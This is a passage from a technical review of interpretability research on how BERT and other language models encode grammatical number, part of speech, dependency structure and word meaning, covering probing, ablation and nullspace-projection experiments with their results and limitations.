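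Removing the noun subspace made BERT worse at choosing between noun forms such as "author" and "authors", but had little effect on its choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Removing the verb subspace made it worse at choosing verb forms, with little effect on noun forms. Neither removal greatly changed the total probability BERT gave to the correct part of speech. For nouns in the subject position, it fell from 0.85 to 0.82 without the noun subspace, and for verbs in the verb position, it fell from 0.54 to 0.50 without the verb subspace.

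General damage is an unlikely explanation, since each removal harmed the choice between forms of either nouns or verbs and spared the other. But the three suites contain only 39 sentences before counting variants, all built to a few patterns. The intervention also comes at the last layer, just before BERT chooses a word. Choosing between "author" and "authors" involves different vocabulary items than choosing between "is" and "are", so the two choices might depend on different directions there even if earlier layers used a shared encoding of number.

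The experiment also bears only indirectly on part of speech and dependency relations. It separates distinctions among nouns from distinctions among verbs, and the Penn Treebank's part-of-speech tags include both. Hernandez and Andreas did not remove the subspace for dependency labels and test how well part of speech could still be predicted, or the reverse.

### Number in nouns and number in verbs

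In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested the separation between nouns and verbs at every layer of BERT, using sentences from Wikipedia. They trained one linear probe for number on nouns, another on verbs, and a third on masked verbs, which BERT has to predict from context. The directions for nouns and verbs were roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly orthogonal in later ones.

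Lasri and colleagues suggest that ambiguous forms may explain why a probe trained on verbs systematically misclassifies the number of nouns in the lower layers. "Walk" is singular as a noun and plural as a verb, but has only one vector at layer 0. A probe that has learned to classify the verb "walk" as plural will therefore classify the noun as plural too.

A single probe trained on nouns and verbs together could still recover number from both, even if they don't share an encoding. For example, if a noun's number n is encoded as (n, 0) and a verb's as (0, n), the two directions are orthogonal, but adding the coordinates gives n for either.

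To find out which encoding BERT uses, Lasri and colleagues removed one probe direction after another until no linear probe could recover number. They then measured how often BERT still preferred "goes" to "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", with the verb masked. The table shows how many directions they removed at some layers and how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost.

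| Layer | Directions removed from the noun | Accuracy lost | Directions removed from the masked verb | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 | 28 | 30 | 1 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most one point at these layers. Erasing number from the noun lowers performance only before the information has reached the verb's position, and erasing it from the masked verb does so only afterwards. Much of the information seems to travel through other words, since performance fell by about 10 points when the masked verb could not draw on the noun directly, and by up to 40 when no word could.

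The most direct test of sharing was to swap the noun's and verb's directions. Removing the verb's directions from the noun did not hurt BERT's accuracy, and removing the noun's directions from the masked verb had similarly little effect. This result is better evidence than the angles alone because these directions affect BERT's predictions. It also agrees with the earlier ablation on a larger and more natural set of sentences.

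However, separate encodings for noun number and verb number mean that number is not separate from part of speech. In the example with (n, 0) and (0, n), which coordinate to change to make a word plural depends on whether the word is a noun or a verb. Turning a singular noun into a singular verb changes both coordinates, although the number stays the same. By Higgins and colleagues' definition, these two coordinates do not form an independent number subspace. The same result can look disentangled if the properties are "noun number" and "verb number", and intertwined if they are "number" and "part of speech".

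Grammatical number in English has two values, so a linear probe can read it from a single direction. Yet Lasri and colleagues had to remove between 17 and 70 directions from noun representations, depending on the layer, before linear probes failed. Similarly, a probe may need only a six-dimensional subspace to predict part of speech even though BERT encodes the same information in many other directions. Hernandez and Andreas found a sign of this when they repeated their ablation with iterative nullspace projection, which removes every direction a linear classifier can use. The probability of a verb in the verb position fell from 0.54 to 0.38, compared with 0.50 in their original ablation.

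In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) also found that number takes several forms in newer models. They studied Pythia-70M, a small GPT-type model, with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a representation as a few active features out of a large learned set. They found distinct features for "plural noun", for "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and for "generate a plural verb". Removing these features from plural subjects made the model produce singular verbs. The corresponding singular features were less effective, which suggests that the model marks plurals and uses singular as the default. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

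The feature for plural subjects combines number with a grammatical role, so separating number by part of speech may not separate it from dependency relations. Solinsky and Pakhomov also altered some features on plural nouns and found no effect on the verb. An experimenter could read number from such a feature without learning how the model makes verbs agree.

A single axis may be enough to describe agreement at the point where a model is about to produce the verb. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) steers agreement along one axis in models ranging from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. The intervention reflects the last word's vector across the plane perpendicular to that axis, only where "is", "are", "was" or "were" is a likely next word. This result is compatible with separate encodings in BERT, because the number of the preceding noun could still be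 encoded along a different axis.

### Directions and neurons

A property can occupy a few directions and still involve most of the neurons, as in the small example of the orthogonal code for "walk". Hernandez and Andreas tested this by training a probe on ten dimensions and then setting BERT's neurons to zero one at a time, each time choosing the neuron whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy on part of speech did not fall significantly until about 512 of a layer's 768 neurons remained, but accuracy on dependency labels began to fall immediately.

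They note that 512 is only an upper bound, because a step-by-step search can miss a smaller set. They also didn't retrain the probe as they removed neurons, which matters a great deal. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) ranked the 9,984 neurons in all of BERT's layers by their weights in a linear probe. When they kept only the top 20% (about 2,000 neurons) and didn't retrain the probe, part-of-speech accuracy fell from 96.0% to 90.2%. When they retrained the probe on only 400 neurons, accuracy was 95.9%.

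In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) found that even fewer neurons held most of the extractable information about properties such as tense, gender and number. Their probe models the vectors for each value of a property as a Gaussian distribution, so it can be adapted to any set of neurons without retraining. Across 36 languages, about 35 of the 768 neurons in the last layer of multilingual BERT captured most of the information the probe could extract, and adding more helped little. These properties differ from the Penn Treebank's 45 tags, so 35 and 512 aren't directly comparable, but much of the difference probably comes from adapting the probe to each set of neurons.

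A model may store a property outside a small set of neurons that is sufficient to recover it. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) trained probes to recover how words group into phrases. Training on 20–30% of the neurons gave the same accuracy as training on all of them, and it mattered very little whether those neurons were the highest-ranked, the lowest-ranked or randomly selected. The number of neurons a probe needs partly reflects how redundantly the model encodes the property. Even if two properties have small sufficient sets that don't overlap, the model may still encode both properties in other neurons.

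In *How Do BERT Embeddings Organize Linguistic Knowledge?*, Puccetti, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta (2021) used a regression that sets many weights to zero to predict 68 properties of whole sentences, such as the share of words with a given part of speech or dependency relation. The regressions for related properties tended to use similar neurons, sometimes across levels of grammar. For example, the share of adpositions (mostly prepositions) grouped with the share of determiner relations, and punctuation tags grouped with the punctuation relation. The second pairing is weak evidence of sharing, because both properties count nearly the same words. One neuron, number 308, kept a nonzero weight in far more of the regressions than the average neuron, so it wasn't specific to one property.

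In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested whether different kinds of agreement share neurons in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contained a grammatical sentence and a minimally different ungrammatical one. For each set, they selected the 1% of neurons whose activation at the end of the sentence differed most between the two versions.

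Three kinds of agreement shared neurons: between subject and verb, between determiner and noun ("these books"), and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers to. Neurons for one kind overlapped with those for the others by 15–23%, compared with 6–8% for phenomena that didn't involve agreement. Two random sets of this size would share about 1%. Different kinds of agreement also shared neurons in Russian and Chinese.

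Some of the overlap may be a response to unexpected words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, keeping the sentences grammatical. The neurons that responded overlapped with the agreement neurons by 13%, which isn't far below the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement.

They also tested whether the neurons matter to the models' judgments by setting the top 1% for each phenomenon to zero. This lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random neurons. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma, so the evidence that models rely on these neurons is much stronger for some models than for others. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also finds that a limited set of components plays a causal role, with a sparse circuit capturing most of the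 subject-verb agreement behaviour in Pythia-1B.

Shared neurons are compatible with the separate directions that Lasri and colleagues found in BERT, because orthogonal directions can involve the same neurons. The experiments also measure different things, since a neuron that responds to an agreement violation does not necessarily encode whether a noun is singular or plural. To test whether the shared neurons have the same function in different kinds of agreement, one would have to disable the neurons found for one kind and measure accuracy on another.

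## Separating sentence structure from word meaning

Sentence structure should be easier to separate from word meaning than part of speech is from dependency relations, because almost any words can fill the same structure. "The walk took an hour" and "The soup needed some salt" have the same dependency tree but no content words in common. Some researchers have trained probes to read the tree from a model's vectors, and others have tested whether those probes also rely on the words. The best-known probe relies on both the words and their order. A third group has trained transformations to separate structure from meaning. These transformations find splits that also work on new sentences, but it is much less clear that language models themselves use these splits.

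### Reading a tree from distances

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019. It doesn't classify words, as the probes in earlier sections do, but measures distances between them. The probe learns one matrix B, multiplies every word's vector by it, and uses the squared distance between two results to estimate how many links separate the words in the dependency tree:

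‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) describes training that adjusts B to minimise the absolute error of these estimates, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence and then over sentences.

"The walk took an hour" has four links: "the" to "walk", "walk" to "took", "hour" to "took", and "an" to "hour". The table shows positions that an ideal B could give the five words.

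| Word | Position after multiplying by B | Links to "took" |
|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| walk | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| took | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| an | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| hour | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |

Each link is a step of length one, perpendicular to all the others, so the squared distance between two words equals the number of links on the path between them. Four links separate "The" and "an", which differ by (1, 1, −1, −1), a vector with a squared length of 4. "Took" and "an" are next to each other in the sentence, but their squared distance is 2 because the path between them runs through "hour".

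Ordinary distances couldn't represent every tree in this way. If a verb has three dependents, each is one link from the verb and two links from the others. Each pair of dependents would then have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three points.

Researchers turn the estimated distances into a tree by connecting all the words with the smallest possible total distance. They score the tree by its share of correct links, or they compare the estimated and true distances with a rank correlation, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. A second version of the probe uses ‖Bhᵢ‖² to estimate a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. In the table, the squared lengths equal these depths.

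The structural probe recovers only the shape of the tree, not which of two linked words is the head or whether a noun is a subject or an object. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, trained it on the English Web Treebank with BERT-large (24 layers, 1,024 numbers per vector). The probe recovered the shape quite well. It found 82% of the links, and its predicted distances had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the true distances.

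However, a probe can score well without detecting sentence structure. In the example, joining every word to its neighbour finds three of the four links and misses only the one between "took" and "hour". Word meaning could also raise the score, because a probe that can identify "drank" and "coffee" could predict that they are linked without any information about the rest of the sentence.

### What the probe relies on

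Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested for this use of meaning with nonsense sentences, which they call Jabberwocky sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem. From a database of 358,534 one-syllable strings that look like English words, they took a subset that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility. They added regular endings by rule, which gave 1,361 invented words. They then replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in test sentences from the English Web Treebank with invented words of the same fine-grained part of speech. For example, "The walk takes an hour" might become "The prusk glanes an olt". The syntax tree and words like "the" and "an" stay the same.

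They trained the structural probe and the perceptron probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and evaluated them on both kinds of test sentence. Both probes learn distances, but the perceptron probe is trained to get the tree right rather than to estimate each distance accurately.

The simplest baseline linked each word to the next. Another predicted the links most common in training sentences of the same length. Neither depends on what the words are, so their scores are identical on ordinary and nonsense sentences. Two other baselines were probes trained on vectors that contain a word's identity and position but nothing about the other words. One used the models' own layer 0, and the other used fastText vectors joined to BERT's position signals.

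The perceptron probe's share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points on the nonsense sentences. It still did better than all the baselines, and with BERT it led the fastText baseline by 20.4 points. The structural probe lost more of its advantage. Its lead in rank correlation over the baseline of common links fell from 0.078 to 0.037 with BERT and from 0.074 to 0.017 with RoBERTa. With GPT-2, it scored 0.580, below the 0.584 from joining neighbouring words.

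These results show that the probes use information about particular words, but not necessarily their meanings. An invented word lacks a usual part of speech as well as a meaning. BERT can look up "hour" as a noun at layer 0, but it has to infer the part of speech of "olt" from its form and the words around it. The treebank counts for relations such as amod showed that a word's part of speech is a good guide to how it attaches to other words, so some of the fall could come from losing part of speech rather than meaning.

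The way the models split words may also matter. When a model split a word into pieces, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first piece, and models probably split invented words more often than familiar ones. This could hurt GPT-2 in particular, because its vector for the first piece doesn't depend on the later pieces.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say the fault may lie with the probes, which were trained only on ordinary text, rather than with the models' knowledge of syntax. They suggest that a fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they didn't have enough invented words to do this. They don't think even a near-perfect score would show a deep knowledge of syntax, because the probes predict only trees without directions or labels. A five-word sentence has 125 such trees, compared with just over a billion when directions and 36 possible labels are included.

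Diego-Simón and colleagues examined other influences on the probe, using BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They also tested the Polar Probe, a 2024 extension that adds labels and directions to the tree. It trains B so that the angle of the difference between two linked words' vectors also encodes their relation and which word is the head.

On the English Web Treebank, both probes missed more links when the two words were far apart or the head was deep in the tree. At a depth of 10, they did about as well as distances between the raw vectors, which require no training.

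To test these factors separately, Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences from templates. Some put adverbs between the subject and the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Other sentences put a noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The mouse by the cat moves". The Polar Probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. The problem was somewhat milder with BERT, which uses the words on both sides. When one clause sits inside another, as in "The mouse that the cat chases moves", the probe found the inner subject-verb link more easily than the outer one, even though the inner link is deeper in the tree. The two words in the inner link are next to each other.

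Grammatical number also affected the Polar Probe, which did worse when the intervening noun had the same number as the subject and when the verb didn't agree with its subject. The positions of words in its space therefore depend partly on number, which the dependency tree doesn't include.

The bias toward nearby words likely arises in part because most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words. Diego-Simón and colleagues also suggest that models may encode trees in a way that a linear probe distorts, or may not encode them fully.

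Diego-Simón and colleagues found that word predictability had little effect. They measured it with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context. They suggest that probes should therefore work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep links. That may hold for sentences like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which combine familiar words oddly. The Jabberwocky result is compatible with this, because invented words lack the familiar meaning and part of speech that an unexpected real word still has.

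### Probe scores and grammatical ability

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with higher structural probe scores handle grammar better, as we might expect if the probe measured how well a model represents syntax. The study covered 32 models with up to eight billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and RoBERTa. It measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and a minimally different unacceptable one, and a model succeeds if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability.

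They trained three probes on each model: the structural probe, an orthogonal version of it described below, and one that picks out each word's head. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's layer 0 vector from its vectors at later layers. They then ran the probes on the acceptable BLiMP sentences and tested whether a model's probe score predicted its accuracy on the benchmark.

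| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

The slope of 0.133 means that models whose structural probe found ten percentage points more links scored only about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The probe scores explained an estimated 5% or less of the variation between models, based on adjusted R², which corrects for the number of predictors. With only 32 models, the regression can't rule out a modest relationship, but it gives no reason to use probe scores as a stand-in for grammatical ability.

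BLiMP's sets cover 13 grammatical phenomena. The structural probe and its orthogonal version predicted accuracy on only one, agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers to. Neither predicted accuracy on subject-verb agreement, which one might expect to depend more directly on the syntax tree.

Even the one positive result may not be due to syntax, since a model with better vectors in general could do well on both the probe and the benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe on word meaning. It predicts how far apart two words are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that don't change with context. These distances contain no information about the sentence, and both words in each pair have the same detailed part of speech, so part of speech can't help the probe. Performance on this control probe still predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, so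 a significant correlation with a grammar test doesn't show that a probe measures syntax.

For each sentence in four of the hardest sets, they also chose the link that should matter most, such as the one between subject and verb, and tested whether the structural probe found it when the model preferred the acceptable sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40–60% of the time for most models. If the probe and the model were each independently right half the time, they would match 50% of the time.

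The probe's overall score for a sentence was hardly more informative. At least five models had significantly higher probe scores on the sentences they judged correctly in only 8 of the 67 sets.

Agarwal and colleagues didn't change the models' representations, so their results don't rule out that the directions the probes find affect grammar. A model might use these directions together with other information, or solve many BLiMP pairs without a full syntax tree.

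### Separate directions for trees and meanings

Limisiewicz and Mareček asked more directly whether a model uses different parts of its vectors for structure and for word meaning. If they trained a separate structural probe for each, the two matrices would be hard to compare, because rotating a probe's output doesn't change any distances. Two matrices that look very different can therefore give the same distances.

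Their orthogonal structural probe avoids this by breaking B into simpler steps. Multiplying by any matrix amounts to rotating the space (possibly with a reflection), stretching or shrinking each coordinate, and rotating again. The last rotation has no effect on distances, so we can drop it. If Vᵀ is the first rotation and s is the list of scaling factors, the squared distance is

‖s ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

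where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Limisiewicz and Mareček train one rotation for all tasks and a separate s for each task. When a task's scaling factor for some coordinate is zero, the task ignores that coordinate.

Suppose the vectors of two words differ by (2, 1, 3) after the rotation. If the scaling for dependency trees is (1, 1, 0), their squared distance in the tree is 4 + 1 = 5. If the scaling for word meaning is (0, 0, 0.5), their squared distance in meaning is (0.5 × 3)² = 2.25. The two tasks share no coordinates, and a rotation preserves right angles, so the subspaces they use in the original vector space are perpendicular.

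For word meaning, they used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific, with "dog" below "animal". The probe had to estimate the distance between two nouns or two verbs in this tree. Other tasks were to estimate how far apart two words are in the sentence and to reproduce randomly generated trees. Each task also had a depth version, making eight tasks in all.

A probe trained only on dependency distances reached a rank correlation of 0.842, and one trained only on WordNet distances reached 0.803. When all eight tasks shared a rotation, the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.832 and 0.792. Without a rotation, the probe could only scale individual neurons, and the correlations were 0.513 and 0.560. Both kinds of information are therefore much easier to read from combinations of neurons than from individual neurons, as Hernandez and Andreas also found for part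 of speech and dependency labels.

The table shows the number of coordinates that pairs of distance tasks shared at layer 16, where the probes for dependency trees did best. The last column is calculated from the sizes of the subspaces and gives the overlap expected if each task's coordinates were drawn at random from the 1,024 available.

| Pair of tasks | Coordinates used by each | Shared | Expected at random |
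|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency tree and WordNet | 126 and 131 | 0 | 16 |
| Dependency tree and word position | 126 and 70 | 23 | 9 |
| WordNet and word position | 131 and 70 | 7 | 9 |
| Dependency tree and random trees | 126 and 262 | 30 | 32 |

Dependency trees and WordNet share no coordinates, even though nothing in the training penalises overlap. Dependency trees share more coordinates than expected with word position. Limisiewicz and Mareček say this is because one can often infer links from relative position. This explanation also fits the bias toward nearby words that Diego-Simón and colleagues found. Dependency trees and WordNet were also separate at layer 6, but less clearly so in the first layer and hardly at all in the last.

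However, the table counts only the coordinates that each probe used. The 126 coordinates for dependency trees might still contain information about meaning that the WordNet probe didn't use, because models often encode a property in more directions than a probe uses. Training a new probe for WordNet distances on those 126 coordinates alone would test this.

The experiment also uses a narrow definition of meaning. Because the WordNet task compares nouns only with nouns and verbs only with verbs, it doesn't show whether the model encodes the difference between nouns and verbs with structure, with meaning, or with both. Limisiewicz and Mareček say that other ways of annotating syntax and meaning might give overlapping subspaces.

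### Keeping structure while the words change

Another way to find structure, without a treebank, is to look for what stays the same when the words of a sentence change. In *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used BERT to make six variants of each of 150,000 Wikipedia sentences. They hid one content word at a time and replaced it with one of BERT's 30 most likely guesses, keeping the part of speech the same. They left most function words unchanged. In one group, "a train ticket is purchased" became "a travel document is acquired" and "a winning vehicle is obtained".

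They then trained a linear map from the vectors to 75 dimensions. The difference between two words' mapped vectors represents that pair of words. Training makes this difference similar for corresponding pairs in two variants of a sentence. It also pushes the difference away from that of the most similar pair from another group in the same training batch. That pair often contains similar words in a different structure, so the map can't succeed by keeping word meaning.

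To evaluate the map, Ravfogel and colleagues took 400,000 content words from other Wikipedia sentences and, for each one, found the word with the nearest vector. The table shows how often the two words shared various properties when the vectors came from ELMo. The last column is a control in which they trained the map on an ELMo with random weights.

| Shared with nearest neighbour | Original vectors | After the map | Map for random ELMo |
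|---|---|---|---|
| Same word | 73.6% | 28.4% | 68.0% |
| Same dependency relation | 58.0% | 69.9% | 46.1% |
| Heads have the same relation | 47.3% | 60.3% | 43.0% |
| Same nesting of phrases up to the root | 16.6% | 25.3% | 14.2% |

The neighbours became much less similar in vocabulary and more similar in structure. The control did worse than the original vectors on all the structural measures, so the improvement depends on what ELMo learned in training. Some of the original vectors' success probably came from words that nearly always have the same role. When Ravfogel and colleagues kept only the parts of speech with the most varied roles, the share of neighbours with the same relation fell to 50.9% for the original vectors but only to 67.1% for the mapped ones. For BERT's mapped vectors, the share across all words was 68.1%.

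A parser trained on only 50 labelled sentences also did better with the mapped vectors than with ELMo's full vectors, although the advantage shrank as the training set grew to 500. From 200 sentences onward, a parser that learned its own reduction of ELMo's vectors was as good at finding links between words as one using the mapped vectors, but it was worse at labelling those links.

The separation is still incomplete, since more than a quarter of the nearest neighbours are occurrences of the same word. The map keeps structure and reduces lexical information, but there is no matching map that keeps meaning and discards structure. Because the variants keep each word's part of speech, they also provide no signal for separating part of speech from dependency relations, so the map can keep both as structure.

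In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) train for syntax and semantics together. They multiply a vector by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks: one for syntax, one for semantics and one for everything else. The more constrained Q is, the stricter the test. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it succeeds only if different neurons encode syntax and semantics. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the space, which lets it find perpendicular subspaces. An invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the space, so the subspaces need not be perpendicular.

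Saha and colleagues trained on 3,900 sentences from a paraphrase collection. For each sentence, they had a paraphrase and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write another sentence with the same structure but different content. They represented each sentence as the average of the vectors of all its tokens. Training brought paraphrases closer together in the semantic block and sentences with the same structure closer together in the syntactic block.

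For the test, they used 627 sentences from a neuroscience study and generated 70 paraphrases and 70 structural matches for each. In the syntactic task, the nearest neighbour should be the one structural match among 70 paraphrases. In the semantic task, it should be the one paraphrase among 70 structural matches. They scored each block by its relative advantage over the other. For syntax, this is

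(accuracy of syntactic block − accuracy of semantic block) / accuracy of syntactic block

with both blocks doing the syntactic task. A score of 0 means that the blocks do equally well, and 1 means that the other block always fails.

| Form of Q | Advantage of syntactic block | Advantage of semantic block |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 |

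The paper's table attributes these results to Pythia 410M, but its text attributes them to GPT-2 XL. Either way, a rotation separates sentence structure from word meaning much better than any selection of neurons. Letting Q also skew the space improves the syntactic score and leaves the semantic score about the same. Perpendicular subspaces are therefore enough for most of the separation, which agrees with Limisiewicz and Mareček's findings in BERT.

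Since these scores are ratios, they don't show how accurate either block is. Accuracies of 80% and 5% would give an advantage of 0.94, and so would 16% and 1%. The retrieval task also measures which property matters more in a block, not whether the other property is absent. If distances in the syntactic block depended mostly on structure but partly on meaning, the structural match could still come first. A probe for meaning, trained on the syntactic block alone, would be a better test of how much meaning remains there.

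It's also unclear how abstract the structure in the syntactic block is. One set of structural matches in the paper includes "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting". Both sentences contain "through", "their" and "when", so a representation averaged over all tokens could match them partly by their function words. Swapping those words while keeping the tree fixed would show how much they contribute to the match.

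### Whether the model uses the split

Finding a split by training for it doesn't show that the model treats the two properties separately. If two linear probes read two properties along different directions, an invertible matrix can always give each property its own coordinate. For example, the matrix

Q = [1 −1; 0 1]

turns every vector of the oblique code for "walk" into (p, n), with part of speech and number perfectly separated. Yet in that same code, erasing number could damage part of speech. The split shows only that both properties are linearly readable along different directions.

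A rotation is a stricter test because it can't make two directions perpendicular unless they already are. But redundancy makes even a perpendicular split easier to obtain, since many directions carry the same information and training can find a pair that happens to be perpendicular. The model's later layers may use other directions.

Saha and colleagues address part of this concern by showing that their method doesn't always find a split. When they shuffled the labels for content and style in an image model, the scores fell to about chance. The method also failed to separate an image's content from its category when the content determined the category. These controls make it unlikely that the separated properties are artifacts of the method, but they don't show that the model uses the properties separately, because the oblique code would pass the same kind of test.

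Removing a subspace and measuring what the network can still do gives better evidence. Saha and colleagues did this with small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. In one experiment, they trained ten networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion signal well (R² = 0.77), and another predicted the strength of the colour signal (R² = 0.76). But removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can therefore carry information about a property without being necessary for a task that depends on that property.

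The subspaces found with an invertible matrix had much larger effects. Removing a 15-dimensional motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%, while removing the colour subspace mainly lowered accuracy on colour. No rotation separated the two properties this well in these networks, so the networks seem to use separate subspaces for motion and colour that are not perpendicular.

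Other recurrent networks learned 11 tasks, some of which required the same computation. Saha and colleagues scored pairs of tasks by subtracting the larger unintended loss in accuracy from the smaller intended one. For two unrelated tasks, the highest score was 0.73 in one type of network and 0.47 in another. For pairs that shared a computation, the score never exceeded about 0.05, even with an invertible matrix. The removal test can therefore fail when two tasks depend on the same computation, which makes its successes more informative.

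The paper's abstract says that syntax and semantics also separate under ablation in language models, but its evidence for language models comes from the retrieval task. A comparable experiment would remove the syntactic subspace while the model is running and test whether the model gets worse at grammar but not at word meaning, then do the reverse with the semantic subspace.

Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier evidence from a 2021 study by Tucker, Qian and Levy, who altered the information that syntactic probes had identified in a model's representations. The changes could affect the model's behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

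## Removing part of speech and dependency labels from BERT

Amnesic probing erases a property from a model's representations and measures how much worse the model does at its usual task. Elazar and colleagues introduced it to find out which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. When they erased dependency labels, BERT's accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, but removing the same number of random directions did almost as much harm. A 2025 rerun with a more careful erasure method lowered accuracy only to 87%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the erasure method, and we can learn little from it about how BERT uses dependency labels or whether it encodes them together with part of speech.

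### Iterative nullspace projection and its controls

In their main experiment, Elazar and colleagues erased one property from the final-layer vectors of BERT's base version and passed the altered vectors to the layer that turns vectors into words. The input includes every word of the sentence, so BERT only has to reproduce a word it was given. Its accuracy before erasure is 94.12%. In a harder version, BERT has to predict a masked word from its context, and its accuracy before erasure is 56.98%.

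They erased properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020). It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project out all the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and project out its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does hardly any better than always guessing the most common label.

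One round is rarely enough, because models often encode a property redundantly. After m rounds with projections P₁, P₂, …, Pₘ, the vector h becomes Pₘ…P₂P₁h. Each round removes up to one direction per label, so 18 rounds with 41 dependency labels remove up to 738 directions.

Any large change to a representation is likely to hurt the model, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removes as many directions as INLP does, but chooses them at random. If this hurts the model as much as INLP does, there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

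The second control, gold-label restoration, adds the erased property back. Each label gets its own list of 32 numbers, which is attached to the erased vector of every word with that label and trained together with the output layer. If accuracy returns to its level before the erasure, the label is enough to make up for what the erasure removed.

### The original results

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties on unmasked words in BERT's input. There are 45 fine part-of-speech tags and 12 coarse ones. All figures are percentages except the number of directions.

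| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal | After gold-label restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
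| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

A probe can find phrase boundaries quite well, but erasing them didn't hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure.

The evidence that BERT uses coarse part of speech is fairly good. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for erasing random directions, and supplying the gold labels restored the accuracy. When words were masked, the effect was concentrated in function words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate".

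The results for dependency labels are much harder to interpret. INLP had to remove 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space to hide the labels from linear probes. Removing that many random directions also ruined BERT's accuracy, and the targeted erasure lowered it by only five points more. Supplying the gold labels brought accuracy back to just 73.78%, so INLP had also removed information that the labels couldn't replace. Elazar and colleagues conclude, partly from the number of directions removed, that INLP must have removed some unrelated features.

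Comparing the restored accuracy with 94.12% slightly overstates the recovery. Adding gold labels and retraining raises accuracy by 3–4 points even when nothing has been removed, so full recovery should bring accuracy to about 97–98%. By that standard, accuracy recovers fully for coarse part of speech but falls about five points short for fine part of speech and about 24 points short for dependency labels.

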